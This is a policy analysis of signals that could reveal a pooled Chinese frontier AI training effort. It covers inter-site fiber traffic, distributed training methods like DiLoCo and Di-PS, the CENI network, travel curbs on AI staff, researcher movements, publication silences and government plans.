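Encryption would hide the parameters, but a tap on the line could show how much data passed, when, and between which points. Data-parallel training would usually produce bursts of nearly equal size in both directions, every ten seconds or so, day and night for weeks. In a 100-day run, each of the two sites would send about 1.7 million TB. Few other uses of a network produce this pattern. Video traffic follows people's waking hours, while a backup goes mostly one way and then ends. If a fault stopped one site, the bursts would probably stop at the other too.

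An operator could remove even these clues by encrypting the whole optical channel and filling the gaps with dummy data. The tap would then record a constant stream whether or not the chips were training.

An analyst would learn more from which sites exchange traffic than from the timing of that traffic. Li, Yu and Wu (2026), researchers at Harvard and Meta, write that it is increasingly impractical to put all of a large run's chips in one building or even one region. Regular bursts of traffic between two Alibaba campuses would therefore be weak evidence of pooling. If the bursts ran between an Alibaba campus and a ByteDance campus, they would be strong evidence that the rivals were training a model together, though not that Beijing had ordered it. The analyst would also need to know who uses each building, since two buildings with different owners could both house ByteDance's chips.

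### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets sites train together over much slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again from it. With 100 steps between exchanges, they send a hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step.

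In *Import AI 398*, Clark describes three changes in a later version, Streaming DiLoCo. The sites send the model in parts instead of all at once, keep training during the exchange, and send only four bits per parameter. Sending the model in parts makes the traffic harder to recognize, because it replaces large bursts with a smaller, steadier flow. DeepMind tested real training only up to 4 billion parameters, although its simulations went to 100 billion.

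For the trillion-parameter model, the savings would be:

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate | Sent by each site in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbps | 1.7 million TB |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 2 TB | 1,000 seconds | 16 Gbps | 17,000 TB |
| Every 100 steps, four bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 1,000 seconds | 4 Gbps | 4,300 TB |

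The largest published run of this kind by 2026 appears to be Chinese. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Defense Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Singaporean university, describes training a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on nine clusters, with a peak of 10,122 accelerators. A central set of servers held the shared model, and each cluster sent its changes when it was ready, about 400 GB at a time. Fast clusters didn't have to wait for slow ones, so an observer would have seen less regular traffic than in ordinary training.

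The system also tolerated unreliable clusters. It had 45 failures in 33 days, 31 of them in one newly built cluster, and the other clusters could keep training while engineers fixed that one. Together, the failures added less than 6% to the training time.

That 6% doesn't include any loss in what the model learns. In a smaller experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and 16 emulated clusters, ordinary training scored 77.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while DiLoCo scored 73.4% and Di-PS 76.1%. The gaps were wider on a reading test, where ordinary training scored 70.3%, DiLoCo 64.6% and Di-PS 68.2%, but Di-PS beat ordinary training by three points on a reasoning test. The loss from Di-PS looks small, but a frontier developer would be relying on it staying small at a much larger scale. By rated speed, the nine clusters equaled only about 3,300 H100s, or roughly 1% of what the 10^27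 FLOP run needs.

The run may not have been an example of pooling, either. Li and colleagues call themselves one of the largest providers of model training, with several clusters of different kinds, which suggests that one organization may have controlled all nine. They also give commercial reasons for splitting training across smaller clusters. For example, ten clusters of 1,000 chips need about 240 network switches, while a single cluster of 10,000 needs about 400.

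### The Future Network Test Facility

In December 2025 China opened a national research network, the Future Network Test Facility (CENI), that could make pooled training across sites easier. It connects 40 cities with over 55,000 km of fiber, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). Its users include the state telecom carriers, universities, Huawei and Baidu, according to 环球网's *未来网络试验设施正式投入运行,完成120项重大创新试验* (2025).

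When China opened its CENI research network, engineers sent 72 TB of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* calculates the speed as nearly 100 Gbps. Exchanging a trillion-parameter model after every 10-second training step would take 16 times that speed, but exchanging it every 100 steps would take only about a sixth of that speed.

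The facility's best-known AI claim is that pooled training over 2,000 km can reach 98% of a single data center's efficiency. Science and Technology Daily reported this in *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025) without describing the test. The number almost certainly comes from an experiment that Purple Mountain Laboratories, the Nanjing institute that houses the facility's headquarters, published four months earlier in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025).

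That experiment used 24 Nvidia H20s. The engineers trained a 101-billion-parameter model at one site, then split the same number of chips between two sites connected by more than 2,000 km of fiber. They measured speed in tokens (pieces of text) per chip per second:

| Settings | One site | Two sites | Two sites as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 337 | 299 | 88.75% |
| Sending data while calculating | 337 | 318 | 94.26% |
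| 128 text samples per step instead of 30 | 415 | 407 | 97.95% |

The 98% therefore compares the speed of 24 chips in two places with that of 24 chips in one. It improved with larger steps because the pipeline fills and empties once per step, and a larger step spreads that delay over more work. The figure doesn't show how efficiently tens of thousands of chips would run.

Scaling up would also increase network traffic. The experiment used pipeline parallelism, in which traffic grows with the amount of text processed, and 24 chips process little text. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, a 10^27 FLOP run would train a trillion-parameter model on about 170 trillion tokens, assuming the model uses all its parameters for every token. If each token required sending 16,384 two-byte numbers across the link, traffic would average about 5 Tbps in each direction, 50 times the speed of the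 telescope transfer.

The network's main advantage is that it can reserve capacity. When the engineers added competing traffic to an ordinary link, each training step in the two-site run slowed from 68 to 171 seconds, but with reserved capacity a step took 70 seconds.

The scheduling software is more relevant to pooling than the 98% figure. In one test, a job couldn't start because another user had taken the chips in Qingyang, Gansu. The scheduler offered to evict lower-priority work, the user agreed, and the job then ran in both Qingyang and Hangzhou. The scheduler can coordinate such evictions across data centers with different owners, which is a small-scale version of the control that pooling requires.

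But Purple Mountain Laboratories built this software for companies that want to adapt existing models, often on a few dozen chips. The laboratory expects frontier developers to prefer chips of one type, under one owner, at no more than three nearby sites.

None of these Chinese accounts names a frontier model trained over the facility. The project's head, Liu Yunjie, told Science and Technology Daily that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters across sites takes more than 500,000 steps, at about 16 seconds each on this network. That comes to about 93 days, but Liu seems to be estimating the length of a full run rather than reporting one that had happened.

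Liu wants to use the network for larger projects. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining computing centers on the scale of 10,000 chips to compensate for China's weaker chips. *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the chip embargo and China's scattered clusters as reasons to develop long-distance links, and reports a test over 2,100 km between Shenzhen and Ningxia. Research like this would make a pooled run easier, but China has reason to do this research even if each company keeps training its own models.

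### Who can watch the fiber

China's state telecom carriers are best placed to see this traffic because they run most of the country's long-distance fiber. In the Purple Mountain design, equipment at each site recognizes training traffic by a standard port number and reports the addresses at both ends to a control center. Beijing could use such records to identify the sites that were training together, without having to decrypt the traffic.

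Outsiders have far less access. A satellite can't detect light in a buried fiber, and measurements of the public internet wouldn't reveal a private circuit. To see this traffic, a foreign intelligence agency would need a tap inside China, hacked network equipment or a source at a carrier. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two include cyber or signals intelligence among their ways of finding hidden compute.

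New cables are much easier to notice because builders need permits, trenches, equipment and amplifier stations along the route. Large projects also appear in government plans years ahead, and the test facility appeared in them a decade before it opened. The State Council listed it as a major science project in 2013, the national planning agency launched it in 2015, and construction began in earnest in 2020, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021).

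However, a pooled run might not need a new cable. China Telecom's equipment can send 800 Gbps on a single wavelength, at least over the 120 km in MEA Tech Watch's example, so two wavelengths on an existing fiber could carry 1.6 Tbps. Each wavelength generally carries less data over longer routes, so more would be needed, but a carrier could still add them by installing equipment in existing buildings. Outsiders would then have to find that equipment purchase among a great many others. China's telecom industry plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), projects 3.8 trillion yuan of infrastructure investment for 2026–30.

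A tender for dozens of wavelengths between two rival companies' campuses would be unusual enough to investigate. Smaller links would prove very little. Qingyang already has 100 Gbps channels to ten eastern cities to sell them computing, according to Liu and colleagues. One such channel could carry the traffic of six training runs, each for a trillion-parameter model, if they exchanged data every 100 steps.

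## Travel restrictions, staff movements and publication silences

A pooled effort would need experienced engineers as well as chips and cables, and Chinese developers have named many of their engineers on papers. Outsiders can look for limits on foreign travel, staff of rival firms moving into one organization, and people or research topics disappearing from public view. The travel limits have had by far the most press coverage, but they are weak evidence of pooling because Beijing has so many other reasons to impose them.

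### Who may leave the country

On February 28, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travelers would reveal confidential information, or that the US would detain them as bargaining chips. The Journal compared the detention risk to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request. There was no formal ban, but GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.

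In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff. According to NDTV, the aim was to prevent leaks and keep employees from deserting. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's management or the government, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees it covered. Officials in Zhejiang were also screening investors before letting them meet High-Flyer's managers.

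Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story with three unnamed sources. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country* reports that the founders could still travel within China.

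Beijing blocked the $2 billion Meta deal in April, and by September Manus was independent again under its original team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that China routinely bars people who may face investigation from leaving the country. Manus had also built its agent on other companies' models, so its founders would have been odd recruits for a frontier training run.

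On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that selected AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Some engineers already had to report their trips. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), ThePrint's republication of the story, notes that Beijing has for years restricted nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. Extending the restrictions to private companies was unusual. Officials were also choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources named technology leaks as a key concern and did not necessarily connect the policy with Manus. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

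New border rules took effect on September 15. They let the authorities stop a citizen from leaving after a breach of technology trade rules that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the story, says this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the requirement covered every restricted person's family.

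Beijing has published the border rules, but the other restrictions in this record are known mainly from a few news organizations' unnamed sources. The last column of the table gives a rough, illustrative judgment of how likely each measure would have been without pooling.

| Date | Measure | Likely motive | Chance without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Warnings against US travel | Secrets, fear of detention | 0.8 |
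| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff's passports held | Leaks, loss of staff | 0.5 |
| March 2026 | Exit bans on Manus founders | Control of the Meta deal | 0.9 |
| May 2026 | Travel approval for selected AI staff | Leaks, loss of staff | 0.6 |
| September 2026 | Exit bans for technology trade violations | Control of technology exports | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | Travel approval for some families | Leaks, emigration | 0.4 |

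The six measures aren't independent, because a government that has decided to treat AI researchers as strategic assets is likely to take most of them in turn. If the whole sequence had an even chance of happening without pooling, observing it could at most double the odds of pooling, raising an analyst's confidence from 5% to about 10%. If the measures were independent, and each was certain under pooling, they would raise it to 43%.

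Bloomberg's sources described restrictions on founders, researchers and executives, who know a company's secrets and could sell the company or leave it. Restrictions on the less famous engineers who keep thousands of accelerators working together would be more informative, because a large training run also depends on them. If officials suddenly restricted these engineers at several rival firms, or also limited their movements inside China, protecting trade secrets would be a less convincing explanation.

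### Following people into one organization

Researchers usually list their employer on their papers, so an analyst can track their career moves through changes of affiliation. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study that tracked scientists this way using more than 600,000 natural science papers from 2003 to 2022. The study counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees when their affiliation changed from overseas to China. On this measure, returns rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* in Times Higher Education.

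An analyst could look for pooling by counting researchers whose affiliation changes from ByteDance, Alibaba or Moonshot to the same institute. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in Roman letters, so someone would have to check the matches by hand.

The available studies of AI talent mostly measure movement between countries. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

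Younger researchers are more likely to stay in China from the start. In the 2019 sample, 37% of the authors with a Chinese first degree worked or studied at Chinese institutions. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing figures from The Economist, puts the share at nearly 70% for NeurIPS 2025, although the two counts may not use the same method. Half of the 2025 presenters had begun their careers in China. This makes a pooled effort easier to staff and harder to notice from abroad, because most recruits would not have to cross a border.

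A pooled effort might need too few people to change any national statistic. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people appeared on all seven. Lists of names are far more useful than totals for detecting pooling.

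If 15% of DeepSeek's 31-person core leaves each year, and one in ten of those who leave joins a particular employer, then on average about half a person (31 × 0.15 × 0.1) would move from the core to that employer each year. Eight people making that move in one year would almost certainly not be a coincidence, but the employer could still be a start-up, since colleagues often leave together. If eight people each from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot joined one state institute in the same year, a government decision would be by far the most likely explanation.

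Author lists are an imperfect guide to staff. DeepSeek's list grew from 223 names to 356 in a year. An influx from rival firms could explain the increase, but so could the two extra papers in the later count, so an analyst would have to look up where the new authors had worked before. The Decoder's figure of 130 employees dates from about the time when the first five papers had 223 authors. Unless the employee figure is much too low, the lists include people who weren't on the company's payroll, such as interns, former employees or outside partners. The lists could also miss transfers, because engineers on loan to a state project could keep their old employer's name on everything they published.

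Job listings might reveal a project before its staff publish anything. A state institute that had never trained a large model might advertise for dozens of engineers who have worked with clusters of 10,000 accelerators. If listings for the same jobs disappeared from several companies' websites at that time, the two changes together would suggest a pooled project. Either change alone would be weaker evidence, because a hiring freeze could explain the disappearances and an ambitious institute with a new budget could have placed the advertisements.

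Company registrations list a firm's shareholders, directors and legal representative, so a new joint company owned by several developers would be easy to spot. But ordinary investment could easily be mistaken for state-led pooling. In April 2026 Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to The Information's *Deepseek*. If they went ahead, registry records would show two rivals as part-owners of a third, whether or not Beijing had asked them to invest. Ordinary competition can also concentrate staff at one company. In December 2025 The Information reported that Tencent was poaching researchers from ByteDance.

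Conference programs show who is presenting and for which employer, but the travel restrictions have made them harder to interpret. A researcher who misses a conference abroad may be working on a secret project or may not have permission to go. Meetings inside China are a better test because an exit restriction doesn't explain an absence there. If well-known engineers from several firms stopped attending conferences both abroad and in China, an analyst would have a list of people to look for in job records, new papers and company filings.

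### Flyorov's missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the most famous inference from a scientific silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. The American journal *Physical Review* published their short note that summer. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant serving at Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded.

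Flyorov found no response, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Papers on fission had disappeared from the American and British journals, and so had the names of the field's leading researchers. He concluded that the research had become secret because the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. He was right, but Soviet intelligence had already obtained British documents about a bomb in the autumn of 1941, so it's hard to say how much his letter contributed to the Soviet program.

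Flyorov's inference was good because he knew what publications to expect. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, and his own discovery should have drawn replies. These physicists worked at many universities that normally competed to publish first, so one laboratory losing interest couldn't explain the gap in publications.

However, the silence was a poor guide to the size of the American project. US physicists voluntarily began withholding fission papers in 1940, when the government had barely begun to fund the research. If Flyorov had gone to the library a year earlier, he would have found a similar gap and might have inferred a large project that did not yet exist. Some of the physicists who had stopped publishing had left to work on radar.

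A Chinese analyst who applied Flyorov's method to American AI in 2023 would have wrongly concluded that the US government had pooled the chips of two leading rivals, OpenAI and Google. In March of that year, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model.

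### Testing the method on Chinese AI

Chinese developers publish enough that outsiders would notice if they stopped. DeepSeek publishes long technical papers with named authors. The latest in the Hoover study's sample covers its V4 model and appeared in April 2026. Moonshot and Alibaba have released the weights, or parameters, of many models, so anyone can run a copy. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

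But DeepSeek publishes major papers irregularly. Johnston and Zegart's first study, from April 2025, covered five DeepSeek papers, and the sixth didn't come out until December. An analyst who treated six months without a major paper as a warning sign would have raised a false alarm that year. DeepSeek published smaller papers in between, including one in October on reading text from images, so a halt in all its publications would be a stronger sign than a long wait for the next flagship model.

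Open weights are an even less reliable baseline, because a company can make money by withholding them. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Customers therefore have to use the model through Alibaba or a company it has authorized. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, so this wasn't a change of policy for its largest models. An analyst can't tell from one unreleased model whether a company withheld the weights to make money or to protect state secrets.

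A pattern across rival firms would be more revealing, but a nationwide silence could also come from a government order against publishing sensitive research, with every company still training its own models. That possibility needs its own column:

| What outsiders could check | Firms close models for profit | Beijing restricts publication | Pooled effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spread over months or years | Several firms within weeks | Several firms within weeks |
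| Firms affected | Those that expect to earn more from closed models | All leading developers, including those that benefit from openness | Those that give up chips or staff |
| New commercial models | Keep appearing | Keep appearing | Slip or stop improving |
| Well-known engineers | Stay at their firms and remain visible | Stay at their firms but publish less | Disappear from several firms, perhaps into one organization |

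Simultaneous silence alone can't distinguish the last two columns. Commercial models can help, because outsiders can test any model a company sells, even if its weights and training methods are secret. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped publishing in the same month but kept selling steadily better models, a publication order would be the best explanation. If their models also stopped improving and their core engineers disappeared, pooling would become much more likely. A severe chip shortage could also stall the models, but it would give the companies no reason to hide their engineers.

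The closest equivalent to Flyorov's missing replies would be a silence about long-distance training. Chinese teams that have trained one model across distant sites would normally go on to publish papers on larger runs with more powerful chips. If these teams all stopped publishing on the subject but continued to publish on others, commercial secrecy would be a poor explanation, since most of them don't depend on selling models for their income.

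So far there is no such gap, since the paper on the nine-cluster run came out in 2026. Its publication is modest evidence against a secret run across linked sites, but almost no evidence against a new campus, which wouldn't need the technique. The evidence is also dated, because teams often take months to publish an experiment, and work finished before a secret project began could keep appearing after it started.

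## Policy documents and government reorganizations

A pooled effort would need government orders as well as chips and engineers, because ByteDance and Alibaba would not hand over their computing hardware without being asked. Chinese officials usually put their orders in writing and publish many of them.

### From the Politburo to a city office

Chinese policy generally passes through four kinds of document: Communist Party leadership documents that set a direction, five-year plans that set goals, ministry documents that tell particular offices and companies what to do, and provincial and city implementation plans that set local targets.

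The national computing power network appeared repeatedly in Chinese policy in 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March, calls for a nationally integrated computing network (quoted in People's Daily, 2026). In April the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, took up the network as one of "Six Networks" of infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics (Xinhua, *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, 2026). Plans for individual sectors followed, including one for digital technology from the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in October (Yicai, *国家信息化“十五五”规划*, 2026) and one for communications networks from three agencies on November 26 (Ma Tong, *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*, 2026).

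The local documents are the most concrete. In *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), two Shanghai agencies invited companies to set up "nodes" where customers in one industry can find and buy compute. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI compute by 2027, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s if officials count in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be a third of what the 10^27 FLOP run needs, but the same sentence of the plan also calls for more than 10,000 companies to use the city's compute.

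Five-year plans are public, but state media publish only short summaries of Politburo meetings. Some ministry notices are published, while others go only to the offices that have to carry them out. Chongqing's plan is marked for public release, which would be unnecessary if every document were public.

An order to pool compute would probably stay unpublished, but it would have to reach many people, including company executives, carriers and provincial officials, and their own documents might reveal it. Shanghai's notice, for example, cites the title and number of the ministry notice behind it, so an analyst who had never seen the ministry's notice would still learn that it existed and what it was for. Agencies also number their documents in order each year, so a gap in the published numbers suggests an unpublished document but doesn't reveal its subject.

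### Reading changes in wording

Analysts compare each plan with its predecessor and look for words that have appeared, disappeared or moved. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one. The increase is a fair measure of attention to AI but poor evidence of pooling, because the previous plan came out in 2021, before ChatGPT.

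A phrase's position can matter more than how often it occurs. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the 2021 plan called only once for strengthening companies' role as the main source of innovation. The new plan devotes a chapter to this and promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners on state-funded projects. A government about to take over those companies' machines would have little reason to write this, except to hide its intentions.

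Chinese plans also use a rough scale of verbs. The October plan for digital technology would "accelerate" construction of the computing network but only "explore" computing in space. The five-year plan uses "explore" for building ultra-large AI computing clusters, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society. It also uses the verb for paths to general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, notes that this is the closest the plan comes to mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The government's annual work report, published the same month as the five-year plan, doesn't mention AGI.

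If a later document replaced "explore" with "complete by 2028" and named an institution to do it, an analyst would have good reason to look for the site. In July 2026 the server maker Sugon announced that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators, but a cluster of any size can serve many customers, so the site might still not be part of a pooled training effort.

### The $295 billion plan

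The strongest current candidate for a central AI project is a draft plan reported in the press. On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Bloomberg cited unnamed people, who said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

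Some parts of the story have counterparts in official statements, but the match is seldom exact:

| | Official statements | The reported draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About 2 trillion yuan of total investment in data infrastructure over five years (January 2025); 4 trillion yuan for computing networks in 2026–30 (July 2026) | 2 trillion yuan, mainly government debt and state funds, without private companies' spending |
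| Who builds | Mainly "enterprises" | State carriers run most sites |
| Chips | Encourage hardware and software under Chinese control | At least 80% domestic technology |
| Date | Standardized links between public computing facilities by 2028 | Scattered data centers joined in one network by 2028 |

The sum may not be new. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that in January 2025, when officials launched guidelines for data infrastructure, they forecast about 2 trillion yuan of total investment. Bloomberg's sources, however, described mostly public money. Either both figures refer to the same program and the state's share is smaller than Bloomberg's story implies, or Beijing has made a much larger commitment since then. Trivium China calculates that the plan comes to about $60 billion a year, compared with $760 billion of capital spending by the largest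 American cloud companies in 2026.

In July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency reportedly drafting the plan, gave the larger figure of 4 trillion yuan. According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), the spokesperson said computing relied mainly on enterprise investment. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bloomberg's story. Enterprises include the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, so the statement doesn't settle how much of the money the state controls.

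Target dates for different parts of the program can be mistaken for an accelerated deadline. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) gives 2030 as the completion date for the whole infrastructure program, while Bloomberg gives 2028 for connecting the data centers. The industry ministry's earlier action plan on interconnection, *算力互联互通行动计划*, had already set 2028 for linking most of the country's public computing facilities by a common standard. The two dates therefore fit an unchanged schedule in which the links come first and the rest of the construction continues to 2030.

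The 80% rule also continues an existing policy. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that Beijing began requiring data centers to buy at least half of their chips locally in August 2025, and by that November had barred foreign accelerators from state-funded projects. It also cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will meet only about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, so the target may be hard to meet.

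Chinese media can also seem to confirm a foreign report when they are only repeating it. Xinhua's July article on the network quoted an expert praising the plan, but it took the quotation from Bloomberg, so it adds no independent evidence.

### One training effort or a public utility?

Pooling requires putting compute from several organizations under one command and using it for one frontier training effort. The draft plan mostly involves new machines, and Bloomberg reports that it is unclear how the network would work with private companies' data centers. The reported goal is wider use of AI in public services such as healthcare, transport and city management. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects the plan to give banks, manufacturers and logistics companies cheaper compute. Neither Bloomberg nor the official statements mention a model, a developer or a training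 run.

The plan could make pooling easier later. It would give a large share of new capacity to a few state companies whose leaders the party appoints, so a future order to pool compute would go to fewer companies and meet less resistance. But this is evidence only of what Beijing could do, because it would be equally true if the carriers spent the next decade selling compute to customers such as hospitals.

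The five-year plan's provisions also concern computing for many users. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the computing network as an attempt to get more out of scarce chips, since the state can do little to speed up chip research. The plan also supports government purchases of computing services, which would make the state one more customer.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025, translated by CSET) invites companies and research institutes to apply for support in developing 22 technologies by 2026. The technologies cover computing, storage, networks, applications, energy use and security. Faster links between data centers would help a training run across several sites. But the ministry sent this open call to every province, whereas a secret national project would be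 more likely to choose its contractors privately.

Officials set out the longest timetable in July 2026, when they presented the network as a future "public utility". China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports three stages, as described by Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen:

1. Pool computing resources nationwide. This is about 70% complete.
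2. Over the next five years, coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first within one company or between companies that agree to cooperate.
3. Let jobs move freely among providers, so that users don't know or care where the work happens. This could take one or two decades.

Gao explains that the 70% in the first stage is the share of China's computing resources that officials have entered in a shared database with real-time updates. The owners still run the machines, but the database would help Beijing requisition them because it would provide a current list of what it could take and which machines were busy.

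The word "pool" is similarly confusing in other documents. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform to "centrally pool" the nation's computing resources, but the platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. The action plan on interconnection would gather public computing "identifiers", which are labels for machines, in one place. The "resource pool" in the 2025 notice consists of data storage. An analyst who searched official English texts for "pool" would therefore find many false positives.

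Even a training run across several owners' data centers might have nothing to do with Beijing. In June, China Securities Journal (2026) quoted Fang Lei, an executive at the computing company Jiuzhang, as saying that developers could buy compute from both Jiuzhang and other providers and use it together over fast private lines. Some lines that used to cost over a million yuan a year now cost 200,000 to 300,000. Fang argued that the customer should do the coordinating because the customer cares most about the cost. Such a run would produce the same traffic between rival companies' sites as a pooled one, but the developer would pay for everything and could leave when the contracts ended.

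National compute totals don't help much either. The industry ministry's plan for telecoms aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). In 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 9.9 million H100s, enough for 34 runs of the size in the worked example. Officials could reach the target with 34 competing developers or with one. The state-run news site Huanqiu had the first case in mind in May, when it illustrated the country's capacity by saying it could train dozens of large models at the same time.

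Unlike these documents, one that ordered pooling would need to name the organizations giving up machines and the body receiving them, and give that body's work priority over existing customers' work. It would probably also cover compensation, since companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders and existing contracts.

### The Central Special Committee

A change in who has authority could reveal more than any plan. The atomic bomb program shows what such a change might look like. By 1962 China's nuclear ministry needed materials and equipment from many other ministries, which had their own priorities. That November, Mao Zedong approved a committee that could overrule them. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it. Its other members were seven vice premiers, including Luo Ruiqing, the chief of the military's general staff, and seven officials of roughly ministerial rank. John Lewis and Xue Litai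 describe the committee's role in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988).

The Central Special Committee had a single product to deliver and a deadline, since the nuclear ministry had proposed a test by 1964 or early 1965. It could direct civilian factories, the army and provincial governments without their agreement. More than 900 factories, research institutes and universities eventually contributed to the bomb. An AI equivalent could order Alibaba to release its chips, Huawei to change its delivery schedule, a grid company to connect a data center campus ahead of other customers, and the army to guard the campus.

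Beijing didn't announce the committee. Its published economic policy in 1962 was to put agriculture first and recover from the Great Leap Forward, and an outsider who read only that policy would have had no reason to expect a bomb two years later.

China now has several bodies with some of the powers a pooled national training effort would need. The closest match is the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which the leadership created in a March 2023 reorganization. The published reform plan lets the commission choose major national research projects, coordinate the national laboratories and oversee the joint development of civilian and military technology. The science ministry serves as its office. On paper, the commission could sponsor a national training effort and bring in the military, but the reform plan doesn't mention a power to take a private company's computers.

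The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, issued October's digital plan and supervises internet companies. Xi also chaired the commission for military-civil fusion when the party set it up in 2017. The NDRC approves large data centers and oversees the National Data Administration, but it is a civilian agency with no command over the army. None of the plans above puts any of these bodies in charge of a frontier model.

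The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 also allows Beijing to requisition civilian property, with compensation, after declaring a mobilization. A declaration that covered data centers would be extremely strong evidence of a pooled effort, but a government that wanted secrecy could use informal pressure instead.

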